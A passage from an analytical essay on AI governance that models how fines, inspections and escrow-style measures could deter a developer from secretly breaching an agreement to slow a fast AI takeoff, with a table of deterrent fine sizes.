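Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while it seeks China's cooperation. Restricting chips lengthens the American lead, which gives American companies more time to be careful. But it also makes China's cooperation less likely, because a government that expects to stay behind has less reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it there. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard may race even while the leader pauses. American companies could still delay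 somewhat without losing their lead. The AI Futures Project thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped altogether, and a wait of two weeks per model would use very little of that time.

### Punishing a breach

Suppose that the developers do reach an agreement and one of them secretly breaks it. A penalty deters only if someone can impose it before the cheat has won. Let the prize be worth 100, and let inspectors have a fixed chance each month of noticing the breach. If they notice in time, they stop the project and impose a fine. If they don't, the developer completes its takeoff and nobody can punish it. Leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, cheating does not pay when

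fine > prize × (chance of finishing unnoticed) / (chance of being caught in time)

The table gives the smallest fine that would deter the developer.

| Takeoff after the breach | Chance of being caught, at 20% a month | Fine needed, at 20% a month | Fine needed, at 60% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 400 | 67 |
| 3 months | 49% | 105 | 7 |
| 6 months | 74% | 36 | less than 1 |
| 24 months | 99.5% | less than 1 | less than 1 |

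Almost any fine is enough in a two-year takeoff, but in a three-month takeoff the fine must exceed the whole prize, and few companies could pay that much. Better inspection makes the most difference for takeoffs between those lengths. If evaluators inside the company raise the monthly chance of detection from 20 to 60 percent, the fine needed for a three-month takeoff falls from 105 to 7.

A government could impose such a fine on a company under its own laws, or cut off its supply of chips. Between states, the only dependable punishment is for everyone else to resume racing. The threat is believable because racing is usually a developer's best response to a rival that races. But the punishment comes too late to undo the breach. A developer that cheats for two months at ten times today's pace gains a lead equal to 20 months of progress at today's pace before the others resume. It may also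 have done its most dangerous work by then, and resuming the race increases the risk to the developers punishing it.

An agreement for a fast takeoff would therefore have to rely on measures that take effect before anyone wins, such as money held in escrow or chips that a third party can switch off. It would also need rules whose violation is obvious. A waiting period is easier to check than a ban on "going too fast", which would lead to arguments about what counts as fast. An evaluator with access to a company's records can see which model did the research and when its training ended.
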